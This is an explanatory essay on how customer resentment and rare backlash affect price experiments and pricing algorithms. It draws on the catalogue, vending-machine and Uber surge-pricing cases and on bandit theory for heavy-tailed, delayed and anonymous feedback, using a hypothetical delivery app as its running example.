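*Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism* (Anderson and Simester, 2010) reports the long experiment at a catalogue retailer, in which the researchers followed over 50,000 customers for 28 months. The retailer sold durable goods such as electronics, clothes and books. Roberto (2012) quotes a description of its usual prices as high, with frequent small discounts and an occasional deep one.

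The experiment used two kinds of catalogue. Discounts averaged 62% in one and 34% in the other, according to Time magazine. The customers of most interest had recently paid more for an item than the retailer was now charging. Among them, those who received the deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the 28 months than those who received the milder ones, a figure that Xie cites. In the deeper-discount group, 34% ordered nothing, compared with 27% in the other group. On these figures, about two thirds of the lost orders were due to people who stopped ordering, and the rest to people who ordered less often.

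The losses were largest among the retailer's most valuable customers, those who had bought most recently and at the highest prices. Revenue from these customers fell by more than $90 each. Total profit fell by about $155,000, or only about $3 for each person in the experiment. An algorithm that measured only the average effect would therefore have missed the much larger effect among the most valuable customers. The losses extended to products that the catalogues had not discounted and lasted for the full 28 months. Anderson and Simester found the same reaction at a second firm selling a different kind of product.

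A price cut angered these customers, who had bought something and later saw the same retailer selling it for less. The experiment is strong evidence that resentment over prices can last, but it does not measure how customers react to a price rise. The discounts were also far deeper than any in a typical price test, and the comparison group received discounts too.

A temporary price rise still creates the same situation when it ends. Everyone who paid $10.50 for dinner last week can now see the same dinner for $10. A switchback experiment repeats this every time the price comes down. Fifty cents on a meal is a much smaller grievance than hundreds of dollars on a computer, but customers who order every week will probably notice the difference.

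Time suggested another explanation, that deep discounts make goods look second-rate and put off customers who care about quality. Anderson and Simester report that they ruled out alternative explanations, and their earlier paper, *Long Run Effects of Promotion Depth on New Versus Established Customers*, also counts against this one. In three large experiments with durable goods sold by catalogue, deeper discounts reduced later purchases by established customers but increased them among first-time customers. If deep discounts made the goods look second-rate, they should have discouraged first-time customers as well.

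*Does Demand Fall When Customers Perceive That Prices Are Unfair* (Anderson and Simester, 2008) reports the nearest comparable test of how customers react to paying more. A mail-order firm charged more for larger sizes of women's clothes. Customers who needed those sizes responded badly, apparently because they thought the premium unfair, and gross profit fell by 6% to 8%. Their grievance was that other people paid less, as it would be in an A/B test on price.

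### A dip that healed

An experiment with vending machines had the opposite result. In *Reference-Dependent Pricing*, Xu (2026) worked with an American company that sells fresh food from machines in offices, hospitals, schools and transport hubs. Xu randomly assigned 818 locations to keep their old prices (367 locations), raise them by 3% (286) or raise them by 6% (165). The new prices lasted three to six months. A typical item cost about $7.75, so the increases were roughly 23 and 47 cents.

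The machines show prices only after somebody activates the screen, so Xu could count visitors separately from buyers. At the locations that raised prices by 3% in August 2024, visits fell sharply right after the increase and recovered over the following months. The share of visitors who bought something also fell, but recovered only partly. By the end of this stage, Xu could not distinguish the effect on total sales or revenue from zero.

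The recovery suggests that customers came to see the higher price as normal. The second stage of the experiment tested this. For two hours on Monday and Tuesday afternoons in March and April 2025, some of the machines in every group charged the same discounted price, 7% below the original level. Customers who were used to higher prices spent more at these machines. A 10% higher reference price, meaning the price customers were used to, was associated with about 1% more revenue over the eight weeks and nearly 3% more in the first four. By the second month the difference had disappeared, presumably because customers had got used to the discount.

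Some of the most price-sensitive customers may have left during the first stage. Xu argues that their absence would reduce sales at the machines that had raised prices, so the true effect of memory should be larger than the measured one. Such departures also make the recovery in arrivals harder to interpret, because the machines identify people only when they pay. The number of visits could hold steady even if some customers never came back, as long as others came more often.

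Xu then used the results to simulate what different firms would earn. One firm ran an ordinary 30-day A/B test of a $10 price against an $8 promotion. If it kept those prices, it made $15.02 a day per machine. If it fitted a standard demand curve to the test data and used that to choose new prices, its profit fell by 30%, to $10.52. This happened because customers in the test had reacted both to the $8 price and to the pleasure of paying less than usual, and fitting the curve counted both reactions as price sensitivity.

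With an accurate estimate of price sensitivity, the simulated firm made 21% more profit than at the test's own prices. The gain rose to 28% when the firm also planned for how each price would affect later reference prices. These profits are less certain than the experimental results because they come from a model in which customers behave exactly as Xu estimated. They still show that a well-randomised test can lead to bad prices if the seller ignores what customers remember.

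Promotions can also change how people shop. *The Long-term and Spillover Effects of Price Promotions on Retailing Platforms* reports an experiment at Alibaba with more than 100 million customers and 11,000 retailers. Randomly chosen customers received discounts on products already in their shopping carts, and sales of those products doubled that day. Over the following month, the same customers looked at more products and bought more often, but they paid lower prices. They also put a larger share of the products they viewed into their carts, possibly hoping for more discounts. These habits carried over to sellers who had never offered a promotion, so discounts offered elsewhere can change what a seller's customers expect.

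### Why the first few weeks cannot settle it

The catalogue customers stayed away for more than two years, while the vending machines' visitors returned within months. The goodwill equation can produce a lasting or a temporary loss, depending on whether the reference price moves. Suppose the delivery app raises its price to $10.50 and keeps it there. The table shows the percentage of orders lost to resentment, first if customers always regard $10 as normal, and then if their reference price moves a tenth of the remaining distance to $10.50 each week.

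| Weeks at $10.50 | Reference price stays at $10 | Reference price adapts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| 13 | 9.7% | 5.2% |
| 26 | 14.7% | 4.0% |
| 52 | 18.6% | 1.3% |

After four weeks, the two cases differ by half a percentage point, which a spell of bad weather could easily hide. After a year, the app earns about $193,000 a week in one case and $234,000 in the other, compared with $200,000 at the old price.

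An app that cancels the increase at the first dip would give up about $34,000 a week if customers were going to adapt. It would also show everyone who had paid $10.50 that the price was now lower. But if it waits for a recovery that never comes, it adds to the damage every week, and in practice some of the customers will have gone for good. (In the equation, all damage eventually fades, so customers who never return need a different kind of model.)

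Differences between the two experiments may help predict which case to expect. The vending machines had little direct competition and stood where the same people passed every day. Their prices rose by a few cents, and everyone at a location paid the same. The catalogue customers could easily ignore the next catalogue, and they had personally paid much more than the new price. A delivery app, like the machines, sells cheap meals to frequent customers, but those customers can easily switch to a competitor. Its managers would need a long test on fixed groups of customers before they could safely assume either outcome.

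### Estimating a state that nobody can see

A seller can try to infer goodwill from a customer's behaviour as a whole. Zhang, Netzer and Ansari (2014) did this in *Dynamic Targeted Pricing in B2B Relationships*, using 21 months of records from an American company that sells aluminium to small manufacturers. The records cover 1,859 buyers, who needed metal on 33,925 occasions. Just over half the time, the buyer ordered without asking the price. Otherwise the buyer asked for a quote, and accepted it 47% of the time.

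The researchers used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each buyer is always in one of a few states that nobody observes directly. The state affects when the buyer orders, how much, whether they ask for a quote and whether they accept it. Prices affect the buyer's chance of moving to another state. The model estimates each buyer's probable state from their behaviour.

A model with two buyer states fitted the data best. "Relaxed" buyers often ordered without asking the price and were less sensitive to it, while "vigilant" buyers were cautious and highly price-sensitive. The seller's prices could move a buyer from one state to the other, and buyers took longer to get used to a price above their reference price than to one below it. In the model, a pricing policy that accounted for these effects raised profit by 52% over the company's actual policy.

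The best policy also resembled dual entitlement, the principle that Kahneman and colleagues found in their surveys. The seller profited most by passing on much of the increase when the price of aluminium rose and keeping some of the saving when it fell.

The study shows that purchase records can contain traces of goodwill, but its evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment's. The company set its own prices, so the researchers had to adjust statistically for its reasons for choosing them. "Trust" is their interpretation of two buying patterns, and the 52% figure comes from a simulation. They included only buyers with at least seven orders or requests for quotes, which leaves out anyone who gave up after one or two bad experiences.

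The aluminium seller had a big advantage over most shops because it knew when a buyer had asked for a price and turned it down. The delivery app's closest equivalent is its record of customers who open the app and close it without ordering, which is one of the proxies it could already use to predict departures.

### Algorithms that include a reference price

Some pricing algorithms learn how customers respond to past prices as well as the current one. Kazerouni and Van Roy's is for a firm that sells a series of similar products, such as a new coat each winter, and it allows demand in any week to depend on several earlier prices. At the start of each season, the algorithm uses Thompson sampling to pick a plausible demand model, then charges the sequence of prices that would be best for the whole season under that model. It updates its estimates from the resulting sales. Total regret grows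 roughly as the square root of the number of seasons, so the average loss per season shrinks towards zero.

This works because customers who felt cheated one season have forgotten about it by the next, and the market is otherwise unchanged. A longer memory also gives the algorithm much more to learn. In the linear version of the model, demand that depends on the previous n prices has 2 + n(n + 1)/2 unknown parameters. With weekly prices, a four-week memory gives 12 parameters, a twelve-week memory gives 80, and a 28-month memory gives more than 7,000.

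Other models avoid this by compressing the whole price history into a single reference price. In Agrawal and Tang (2024), in *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Long-term Reference Effects*, demand at price p with reference price r is

D(p, r) = H(p) + η⁺ × max(r − p, 0) − η⁻ × max(p − r, 0).

H(p) is what demand would be if customers did not remember past prices. The second term adds sales when the price is below the reference, and the third removes sales when it is above. Customers are loss-averse if η⁻ is larger than η⁺, which means that a price above the reference loses more sales than a price the same amount below it gains.

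The best policy depends on how customers form the reference price. Many models use exponential smoothing, which gives recent prices the most weight, as in the adapting column of the table above. If customers are also loss-averse and H(p) is a straight line, a seller can do almost as well with one well-chosen fixed price as with any changing sequence. Agrawal and Tang instead assume that customers compare a price with the simple average of all past prices, which price-tracking websites make easy to find. After two years of weekly prices, one week at an extra 50 cents raises that average by less than half a cent. Under this assumption, the revenue gap between a fixed price and the best changing sequence can keep growing, and starting high and only reducing the price is the best policy or very nearly the best.

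Agrawal and Tang's algorithm learns such a policy with regret that grows roughly as the square root of time. That matches the best possible rate for a seller whose customers have no memory, so accounting for memory need not make learning much slower. But the seller must know how customers average past prices and be able to calculate that average from its own past prices. The Alibaba experiment suggests that other sellers' prices matter too. *Pricing Today, Shaping Tomorrow* notes that Arnoud den Boer and Bora Keskin have studied learning when the seller cannot observe the reference price, though they assume exponential smoothing and linear demand.

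*Pricing Today, Shaping Tomorrow* also shows how much a seller can gain when it can observe the relevant state. In simulations of a service with a backlog of orders, an algorithm that allowed for the effect of each sale on later customers had 41% less regret than one based only on the current sale. A company cannot count its customers' goodwill as it can count a backlog, so it has to rely on estimates like those from the aluminium data.

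Reference-price models also assume that any price below the reference pleases customers. In Agrawal and Tang's model, a steady series of price cuts keeps customers feeling they are getting a bargain. But deep cuts drove away many of the catalogue retailer's best customers, who had already bought at the higher price. To learn to avoid this, an algorithm would need data on what each customer last paid, as well as the general reference price.

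### Surge pricing and retention at Uber

A company may give up some profit now to protect future sales, even if no algorithm has measured what those sales are worth. Uber's surge pricing, which raises fares when and where drivers are scarce, may be an example. *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) uses Uber's data to model the market and compares surge pricing with fares that depend only on distance and duration. In the model, surge pricing increased riders' surplus, the value of their trips beyond what they paid, by 3.57% of gross revenue. It reduced drivers' surplus by 0.98% of gross revenue and Uber's current profit by 0.50% of gross revenue.

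An earlier version of the paper, Castillo (2020), used data from Houston in the spring of 2017 and estimated a larger loss of profit. It suggested that Uber might accept such a loss because satisfied riders come back, so the company may care more about rider surplus than about short-run profit. The general level of fares supports this explanation, since it was well below the level that would have maximised short-run profit and exactly where rider surplus was highest.

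The loss of profit may have less to do with retention than it seems, because it is measured against what Uber would have done without surge pricing. The 2020 version assumes that Uber would have chosen the single fare level that was best for riders. That level is higher than the average fare under surge pricing, because fares that are too low at busy times leave drivers scarce and make the whole service work badly. Surge pricing prevents this, which allows lower fares for the rest of the day. Part of the loss therefore comes from comparing surge pricing with an alternative that has higher average fares.

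Uber may also have kept fares low to discourage competitors. Its rival Lyft had left Houston in 2014 and did not return until May 2017, a few weeks after the data end. Fares set for this purpose could look the same as fares set to keep riders loyal.

Rider surplus also leaves out resentment. Castillo estimates this surplus from how riders respond to fares and waiting times, so a rider who pays double to get home in the rain counts as better off than one who finds no car, even if she feels cheated. Castillo concludes that riders' complaints about surge pricing are mostly mistaken, since they would pay more on average without it. Honolulu, New Delhi and Singapore have still banned or capped surge pricing.

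## Rare and very large losses

A scandal, the delivery app's other hidden cost, doesn't show up in the sales data until it happens, whereas a gradual loss of goodwill shows up at least faintly. At $10.50 a meal, the app has a 0.5% chance each week of a scandal that loses it $10 million.

Rare and very large losses from customer backlash can be hard to learn about for three reasons. The trigger may be rare, as when customers accept a price on an ordinary night but are offended by it in an emergency. The response may be rare, as when a price offends people every week but they seldom do anything the public notices. The loss may also come all at once, with no smaller losses beforehand to show how large it will be. A seller can prepare for a rare trigger by writing a rule for the emergencies it can imagine. Rare responses and losses that come all at once are harder to prepare for, because the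 seller may wait years for evidence and can easily misread it.

### Surge pricing in an emergency

In December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. Uber's fares in the business district rose to four times their earlier level as people rushed to leave, CNNMoney (2014) reported. Surge pricing starts automatically, as Curran (2014) explains in *An Apology*, a statement on Uber's website. A siege and a rainstorm can both leave a city short of cars, so the numbers of riders and cars could not show that this was an emergency.

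Uber's staff were slow to react too. Netimperative (2014) reported that several hours into the siege, the company was still defending the fares on Twitter as a way to bring in more drivers. Uber then offered free rides and refunded the higher fares. Curran calls the failure to stop surge pricing immediately "the wrong decision". Five months earlier, Uber had announced that it would cap fares during emergencies in the United States, but CNNMoney could not tell whether it had a similar policy elsewhere.

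On the night of 3 June 2017, three men drove a van into pedestrians on London Bridge and then attacked people nearby with knives. John (2017), in *Uber Criticized for Surge Pricing During London Attack*, quotes a user who complained of fares at 2.1 times the normal level. CNNMoney's *Uber criticized for surge pricing after London terror attack* gives the timing. The first emergency calls came at 10:08 pm, and police had killed the attackers within eight minutes. Uber switched off surge pricing around the attack by 10:50 and across central London by 11:40, which was 42 and 92 minutes after the first calls. (HuffPost reported that fares seemed to stay high for as long as two hours.)

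By then, Uber had a routine for such events. Elvidge (2017), in *London Bridge Attack*, says the company suspended surge pricing as soon as it heard the news, as it had after the attacks in Westminster and Manchester, and made rides from the area free. The delay occurred because Uber first had to find out about the emergency. Bertini and Koenigsberg (2021), in *The Pitfalls of Pricing Algorithms*, recommend that companies put someone in charge of the algorithm, set limits to prevent extreme surges, and override it when necessary. A fixed limit works before anyone hears the news, but it can also hold down fares on ordinary busy nights, when higher fares help bring out drivers.

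An algorithm could hardly have learned this rule from its own sales. Suppose fares in a large city surge 10,000 times a year and one surge coincides with an attack. The other 9,999 bring in good revenue, and so does the one during the attack until the company refunds the riders. Surges therefore look excellent on average. Labelling emergencies separately would help, but the algorithm would have only one example a year to learn from.

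People already know the norm, so they do not need to wait for examples. The Canadians who condemned the snow-shovel price in the 1980s were judging a similar case. But a simple rule can fail too. Turning off surge pricing would have spared Uber much of the criticism in Sydney, but it started a boycott in New York in January 2017. Taxi drivers there stopped serving Kennedy Airport for an hour to protest President Trump's travel ban, and Uber announced that it had turned off surge pricing at the airport. Many people saw this as strikebreaking, and #DeleteUber became the top trending topic on Twitter that night, as Hansen, Kupfer and Hennig-Thurau (2018) recount in *Brand crises in the digital age*.

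### What a record without scandals can show

The delivery app's problem is a rare but expensive customer backlash. Ignoring customers who leave, the higher price brings in an extra $37,500 a week but causes scandals that cost an average of $50,000 a week, so the app loses an average of $12,500 a week.

Most sellers who tried this price would not find that out. If 100 of them charged $10.50 for a year, about 77 would see no scandal (0.995⁵² ≈ 0.77), and each of those would gain $1.95 million. The other 23 would lose $9.4 million on average. The average across all 100 is a loss of $650,000, but a manager at one of the 77 could recommend the price in good faith, based on that seller's own results.

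To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one scandal, a seller would have to charge $10.50 for

ln(0.05) / ln(0.995) ≈ 598 weeks,

or eleven and a half years.

More customers do not shorten this wait. The app could detect departures with only about 15,000 customers at each price, because each customer decides separately whether to leave. A scandal affects the whole company, so a week with 100,000 customers still counts as one observation. Testing the price on fewer people may reduce the risk, but perhaps not in proportion, because a few shared screenshots can start a scandal, as Instacart's price tests showed.

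Doctors face the same problem when a treatment has not yet harmed anyone. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons of a formula often called the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n trials, and n is above 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

The rule follows from the chance of a clean record. If the weekly risk is p, the chance of n weeks without a scandal is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

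(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

With any higher risk, such a long clean record would be less than 5% likely.

| Weeks without a scandal | Upper limit on the weekly risk | Average weekly cost at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | $5.3 million |
| 52 | 5.8% | $577,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | $150,000 |
| 800 | 0.375% | $37,500 |

(The first row uses the exact formula, because four weeks are too few for the rule of three.)

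The higher price breaks even at a weekly scandal risk of $37,500 / $10 million = 0.375%. The seller therefore needs about 800 weeks without a scandal, more than fifteen years, to show that the risk is below this level. By then, the market would have changed so much that data from the early years would be of little use for estimating the current risk. At the true weekly risk of 0.5%, fewer than 2% of sellers would go 800 weeks without a scandal.

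However, the upper limit is not a good estimate of the risk. A seller who took the 5.8% limit after one year as the actual risk would expect to lose $577,000 a week and would never try a higher price. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using cautious limits like this in decisions can backfire. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that in drug safety, too, the rule can make side effects that nobody observed in the trials look more common than they are.

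The paper on informative priors recommends combining the record with other knowledge of the risk. Suppose the seller starts with a belief equivalent to having seen one scandal in 200 weeks. After a year without a scandal, its estimate is one in 252 weeks, or 0.4%. The expected loss is then about $39,700 a week, which is still too high to justify the higher price. After 67 weeks without a scandal, the estimate falls just below break-even, and the seller wrongly concludes that the higher price is profitable.

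A seller who starts by treating every risk from 0% to 100% as equally likely would estimate the cost at about $185,000 a week after one year without a scandal. A seller who divides the number of scandals by the number of weeks would estimate it at zero. All three sellers have the same evidence, so their estimates depend almost entirely on what they believed beforehand.

### Why averages mislead

A standard bandit compares the average reward at each price. Until the first scandal, its average at $10.50 is $237,500 a week, against $200,000 at $10. A scandal in week 10 pulls the $10.50 average down to a loss of $762,500 a week, and the bandit switches to $10 at once. But a scandal in week 300 reduces the average only to about $204,000, so $10.50 still has the higher average.

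For about 26% of sellers, the first scandal comes too late to change which price looks better. An early scandal can cause the opposite error. If the weekly risk were only 0.1%, scandals would cost an average of $10,000 a week and the higher price would be well worth charging, but a scandal in week 10 would still make the bandit abandon it.

Because of scandals, the weekly result at $10.50 has a standard deviation of about $705,000. The true difference in average weekly results between the two prices is only $12,500. Reducing the standard error to that size would take about 3,200 weeks, or 61 years.

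The example gives every scandal the same cost, but real scandals vary. If a few cost far more than the rest, the distribution of costs has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, extreme values account for much of the total. Suppose the chance that a scandal costs more than x dollars is proportional to 1/x^1.1. The largest 1% of scandals then cause about two thirds of the total cost. A seller who has been through ten scandals has probably not had one that large, so the average cost of its scandals will usually be far below the true average.

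*Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) analyses how bandit algorithms perform when rewards are occasionally extreme. Most earlier theory assumed that extreme rewards are about as unlikely as they are under a bell curve, in which case the average settles quickly and large errors are very unlikely. If we know only that the variance is finite, the ordinary average is much less reliable. Reducing the chance of an error of a given size from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000 can take 50 times as much data. With better estimators, the same reduction takes only a little more than twice as much.

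### Robust estimators and discarded scandals

These better estimators are called robust because a few extreme values have little effect on them. One is the truncated mean, which leaves out any reward beyond a certain limit and raises the limit as data accumulate. Another is the median of means, which divides the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. Bubeck and colleagues prove that if the variance is finite, a bandit using either estimator can limit the growth of its regret to the logarithm of time, the same rate as with well-behaved rewards.

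Both estimators would discard the scandal losses that the delivery app needs to learn about. At 95% confidence, a truncated mean leaves out any scandal that happens before about week 600. The seller must wait almost exactly that long for a 95% chance of seeing one, because both figures come from dividing ln(20), or about 3, by the weekly risk of a scandal.

The median of means uses 24 blocks at the same confidence level. Over 600 weeks, the app can expect three scandals, which affect at most three of the 24 blocks. The median is therefore still $237,500, the same as it would be without scandals. Scandals would start to affect it only once about half the blocks contained one, which would take around 3,300 weeks.

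This is consistent with the theory. After 600 weeks, the truncated mean's guaranteed margin of error is still about $200,000 a week, four times the average weekly cost of scandals. Bubeck and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The worst case in their proof is an option that usually pays nothing and very rarely pays a large sum. This resembles a scandal, except that the rare large sum is a gain instead of a loss.

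Robust estimators help when extreme values are errors, such as a mistyped order for 10,000 meals, but not when extreme values make up most of the cost. *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (2021) covers even heavier tails, where the true average is not finite and both of these estimators fail. It averages medians instead, but a loss that happens once in 200 weeks barely affects the medians either.

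The bandit that Bubeck and colleagues use adds a margin of error to each option's estimated reward and picks the option with the highest total. This encourages exploration, but it also makes the bandit keep choosing a price whose worst outcome has not happened yet.

Engineers who design for rare disasters often simulate them instead of waiting for real ones. *Safe Start* (Lam and Meesena, 2026) studies algorithms that minimise ordinary losses plus a penalty for the probability of a catastrophe. They use simulations that can produce the rare event more often than it would really occur and then correct for the added frequency. In one example, an ordinary simulation needed 10,000 times as many samples at each step to be as stable.

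The starting point of the search also matters. In the same example, algorithms that started on the risky side of the best solution almost always failed, whatever their step size, while those that started on the safe side succeeded if their step size was suitable. A seller cannot reliably simulate public anger, but it can start from prices its customers already accept. Learning algorithms designed to avoid irreparable errors also start from safe choices.

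### How a complaint becomes a firestorm

The 0.5% weekly risk in the example is invented, but research on how posts spread online suggests where a real one might come from. *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) examines about a billion cascades on Twitter in 2011 and 2012. Each cascade began when someone posted a link to a news story, video, picture or petition, and included everyone who then passed it on.

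The average cascade contained 1.3 posts, including the original. About one in 4,000 reached 100 posts, one in 100,000 reached 1,000, and about one in a million was what Goel and colleagues call a viral hit. *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (Goldstein, Watts and Goel, 2012) had already reported very similar patterns in seven kinds of online activity, including games and messaging services.

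Suppose that 500 of the delivery app's customers complain online each week, and that a scandal begins whenever one complaint reaches 1,000 posts. If one complaint in 100,000 spreads that far, the weekly risk is 500 / 100,000 = 0.5%, as in the example. If a scandal instead required a level of sharing that only one complaint in a million reaches, the risk would be only 0.05%, even though customers would be just as angry. Scandals would then cost an average of $5,000 a week, and the higher price would be profitable.

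These rates depend on what people are sharing. *Why Do Cascade Sizes Follow a Power-Law?* (2017) uses data in which about one Twitter rumour in 100,000 reached more than 10,000 people. Cascades of 1,000 posts were equally rare in the data of Goel and colleagues. Neither study measured complaints about prices, which may spread more or less easily than videos or rumours.

Goel and colleagues also found that even the largest cascades grew mostly through broadcasts, in which many people pass on a post directly from the same account. Whether a complaint becomes a scandal may therefore depend on whether somebody with a large audience happens to repost it. But petitions spread more from person to person, and complaints might spread the same way.

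It is hard to predict which customer complaints will spread. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to forecast the size of Twitter cascades before they began. Even with unusually detailed data, including how well the same content had done before, their best model explained less than half of the variation in size. Simulations suggested that better data would not help much, because even small errors in estimating a post's appeal make its success much less predictable.

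An earlier model explained only about a third of the variation, although its predictions were very accurate on average. Similarly, a seller might learn how often complaints spread but not be able to predict which ones will. Forecasts get much better once a post has begun to spread, but by then a backlash may already be under way.

### How common and how harmful firestorms are

Some commentators argue that companies worry too much about firestorms because people soon forget them. Hansen and colleagues tested this with German data from 2012 to 2014. They searched for tweets that contained both "shitstorm", the usual German term for a firestorm, and the name of one of 700 major brands. They counted a firestorm if at least ten tweets mentioned it on one day, and found 78.

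The 78 firestorms amount to about four a year for every 100 brands. Price increases caused only two of them, one at McDonald's and one at the second-hand clothing site Kleiderkreisel. That is about one price-increase firestorm a year for every 1,000 brands, or 0.1%, compared with the 23% annual risk invented for the delivery app.

The comparison understates the risk, however, because most brands were probably not charging a price that customers thought unfair. If only one brand in 100 charged such a price each year, those brands would have had about a 10% chance a year of a firestorm, compared with the roughly 18% at which the delivery app's higher price breaks even. But most of the firestorms in the study were much smaller than a $10 million scandal. A typical one lasted about ten days and involved roughly 370 tweets.

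To measure the damage, Hansen and colleagues used daily surveys by the polling company YouGov, which asks people what they think of each brand's quality, value and reputation. Data were available for 60 of the firestorms. For each brand, the researchers extended the trend from the year before the firestorm and compared it with the actual scores in the following week and two years later.

In the first week, 58.3% of the brands scored below their forecast, by an average of 3.4%. After two years, 40% did, by an average of 6.9%. These percentages are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that firestorms can do lasting harm, because the study had no comparison group of brands without a firestorm. Even if firestorms had no effect, about half the brands would probably fall below their forecasts. Chance alone would produce a first-week result at least this bad about one time in eight, and the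 two-year figure is below half.

The larger average fall after two years does not show that the damage grew either. A forecast based on one year's trend becomes less accurate the further ahead it goes, so we should expect larger misses in both directions, and this average covers only the brands that scored below their forecast.

Comparing firestorms with one another is more informative. Those with more tweets were followed by worse brand scores, both in the first week and two years later, and neither result is likely to be due to chance. Failures of a product or service did more damage than offensive advertising or statements. The number of tweets may partly reflect how badly the company had behaved, so this does not prove that the tweets caused the damage.

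People forgot most of these events. When 997 consumers were surveyed about two years later, 23.7% remembered a firestorm at the brand they were shown, and only 10.2% could identify the reason. The commentators therefore seem to be right about the typical firestorm but not about the largest ones.

The sample included only two price increases, so the study cannot show whether anger about prices lasts longer than other kinds. It also measured opinions rather than sales, and Hansen and colleagues suggest that sales may recover sooner. The $10 million that a scandal costs the delivery app is therefore still an assumption, and a few small firestorms would not show whether that figure is too high or too low.

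## Attribution: finding which decision caused the backlash

A seller that knows it has lost customers, and what they were worth, still has to work out which decision to reverse. The delivery app may have changed its meal prices, delivery fee and choice of restaurants in the months before a customer left. If it blames the wrong change, it will undo something harmless and keep whatever drove her away.

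### Losses without labels

Anonymous feedback is feedback that doesn't identify which earlier decision caused it. A price test with two fixed groups avoids this problem because each customer has seen only one price. In a switchback experiment, everybody pays $10 in some weeks and $10.50 in others, so the order history of a customer who leaves contains both prices and doesn't show which one caused the departure.

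*Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke et al., 2018) provides a standard model of this problem. In each round, an algorithm picks one of K options, and the resulting reward arrives a random number of rounds later. At the end of each round, the algorithm sees only the sum of the rewards that arrived in that round, with no record of which choices produced them.

Losing the labels turns out to cost very little. Over T rounds, worst-case regret is roughly

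√(K × T × log K) + K × E[d],

where E[d] is again the average delay. Apart from logarithmic factors, this matches the guarantee for an algorithm that receives every reward with its label. The condition is that the algorithm must know the average delay, or at least an upper limit on it, before it starts.

The algorithm handles this by playing one option for a long stretch, so that most of the rewards arriving in that time come from that option. Some rewards from the previous stretch arrive during this one, and some from this one arrive during the next, but on average the resulting error is at most E[d] rounds' worth of reward, which matters less the longer the stretch is. The algorithm then drops any option that is clearly worse than the best one and plays the rest for longer to detect smaller differences.

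In this model, each choice has one effect, which arrives all at once. *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2021) lets the effect spread over several rounds, as when an angry customer first orders less, then asks for a refund and finally leaves. Its algorithm assumes that no effect lasts more than d rounds after the choice. It plays each option for at least 2d + 1 rounds and learns only from the last d + 1, when everything that arrives must come from the current option. Learning is strictly harder without labels showing which choice caused each effect. With ten prices and effects that last twelve rounds, regret is about 2.4 times what it would be with labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

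Suppose again that each week at $10.50 costs the delivery app $50,000 in customers who leave twelve weeks later. Counting that loss, a week at $10.50 is worth $187,500, compared with $200,000 for a week at $10. But the app records only one total per week, its margin minus the value of the customers who left that week. The table shows the average total it would record for each price if it kept alternating between them.

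| Schedule | Recorded at $10 | Recorded at $10.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks at each price | $150,000 | $237,500 |
| 52 weeks at each price | $188,000 | $199,000 |
| 13 weeks at each price, using only the last 7 | $157,000 | $230,000 |
| 25 weeks at each price, using only the last 13 | $200,000 | $187,500 |

With four-week stretches, the price is always back at $10 twelve weeks after a week at $10.50, so the app counts every loss against the wrong price. Even a year at each price is too short. Without discarding any data, the app would need stretches of more than 96 weeks to rank the two prices correctly. The last schedule follows the rule of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues and gets the right answer within a year. The third follows the same rule, but with the delay before customers leave wrongly set to six weeks.

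Knowing the delay is therefore essential, but a seller has little evidence for estimating it, since reactions lasted for very different lengths of time in the catalogue and vending-machine experiments. The guarantees also matter most over very long runs. Pike-Burke and colleagues simulated 250,000 rounds, in some cases with an average delay of 50 rounds. For an app that sets one price a week and waits twelve weeks for departures, a run with the same ratio of length to delay would take 60,000 weeks, or more than 1,100 years.

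### Losses that nobody reports

Pike-Burke and colleagues assume that every outcome arrives eventually, and that good and bad outcomes are equally slow. Han (2026), in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, drops both assumptions, so bad outcomes may take longer than good ones, and some may never arrive. The feedback is only partly anonymous, however, because each report still includes which option the algorithm chose, though not when it chose it.

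Han's main algorithm assumes the best possible value for each missing outcome and divides its choices evenly among the options that could still be the best. It can learn even if no outcomes are ever reported for the best option, but the unreported losses from each worse option must add up to less than the gap between that option and the best one.

The delivery app can use this condition as a rough guide. Its higher price, $10.50, earns an extra $37,500 a week in margin but loses $50,000 a week in departures, so it is worse by $12,500 a week. For the data to show this, more than three quarters of the departures must eventually be recorded under $10.50. If fewer are, the higher price still looks better, because the visible loss is smaller than the extra margin. Assuming that missing outcomes are good does no harm when they are, but when a customer silently stops ordering, the missing outcome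 is usually bad.

When the hidden losses are as large as the gap between two prices, no algorithm can do well. Suppose that 10% of customers fall silent at each price, and that the prices are otherwise equally good. The silent customers at one price are content, while those at the other have all left. The seller's data look the same whichever price is the bad one, so any algorithm has to guess, and on average it loses half the difference between the prices in every round, no matter how long it runs.

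This can happen even when reports are frequent. Han constructs two cases in which reports on the worse option arrive immediately more than seven times out of eight. The two options differ by an eighth of the maximum reward. Every algorithm loses an average of at least a quarter of that difference per round in one of the two cases, however long it runs.

### Several causes of one departure

The models of anonymous feedback also assume that the effects of separate decisions add up, but resentment may not work that way. Suppose the app raises its meal price, delivery fee and service charge by 50 cents each. A customer would have accepted any two of these increases, but all three together make her leave, and the app loses $200.

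Reversing any one of the three increases would have kept her, so by that measure each cost $200, or $600 in total. Splitting the loss equally gives about $67 each, which adds up to the actual $200 but understates what the app would gain by reversing one increase. An algorithm that introduces the increases one at a time would attribute the whole loss to the last one. Because the loss depends on the combination of increases, it can't be described by a single figure for each.

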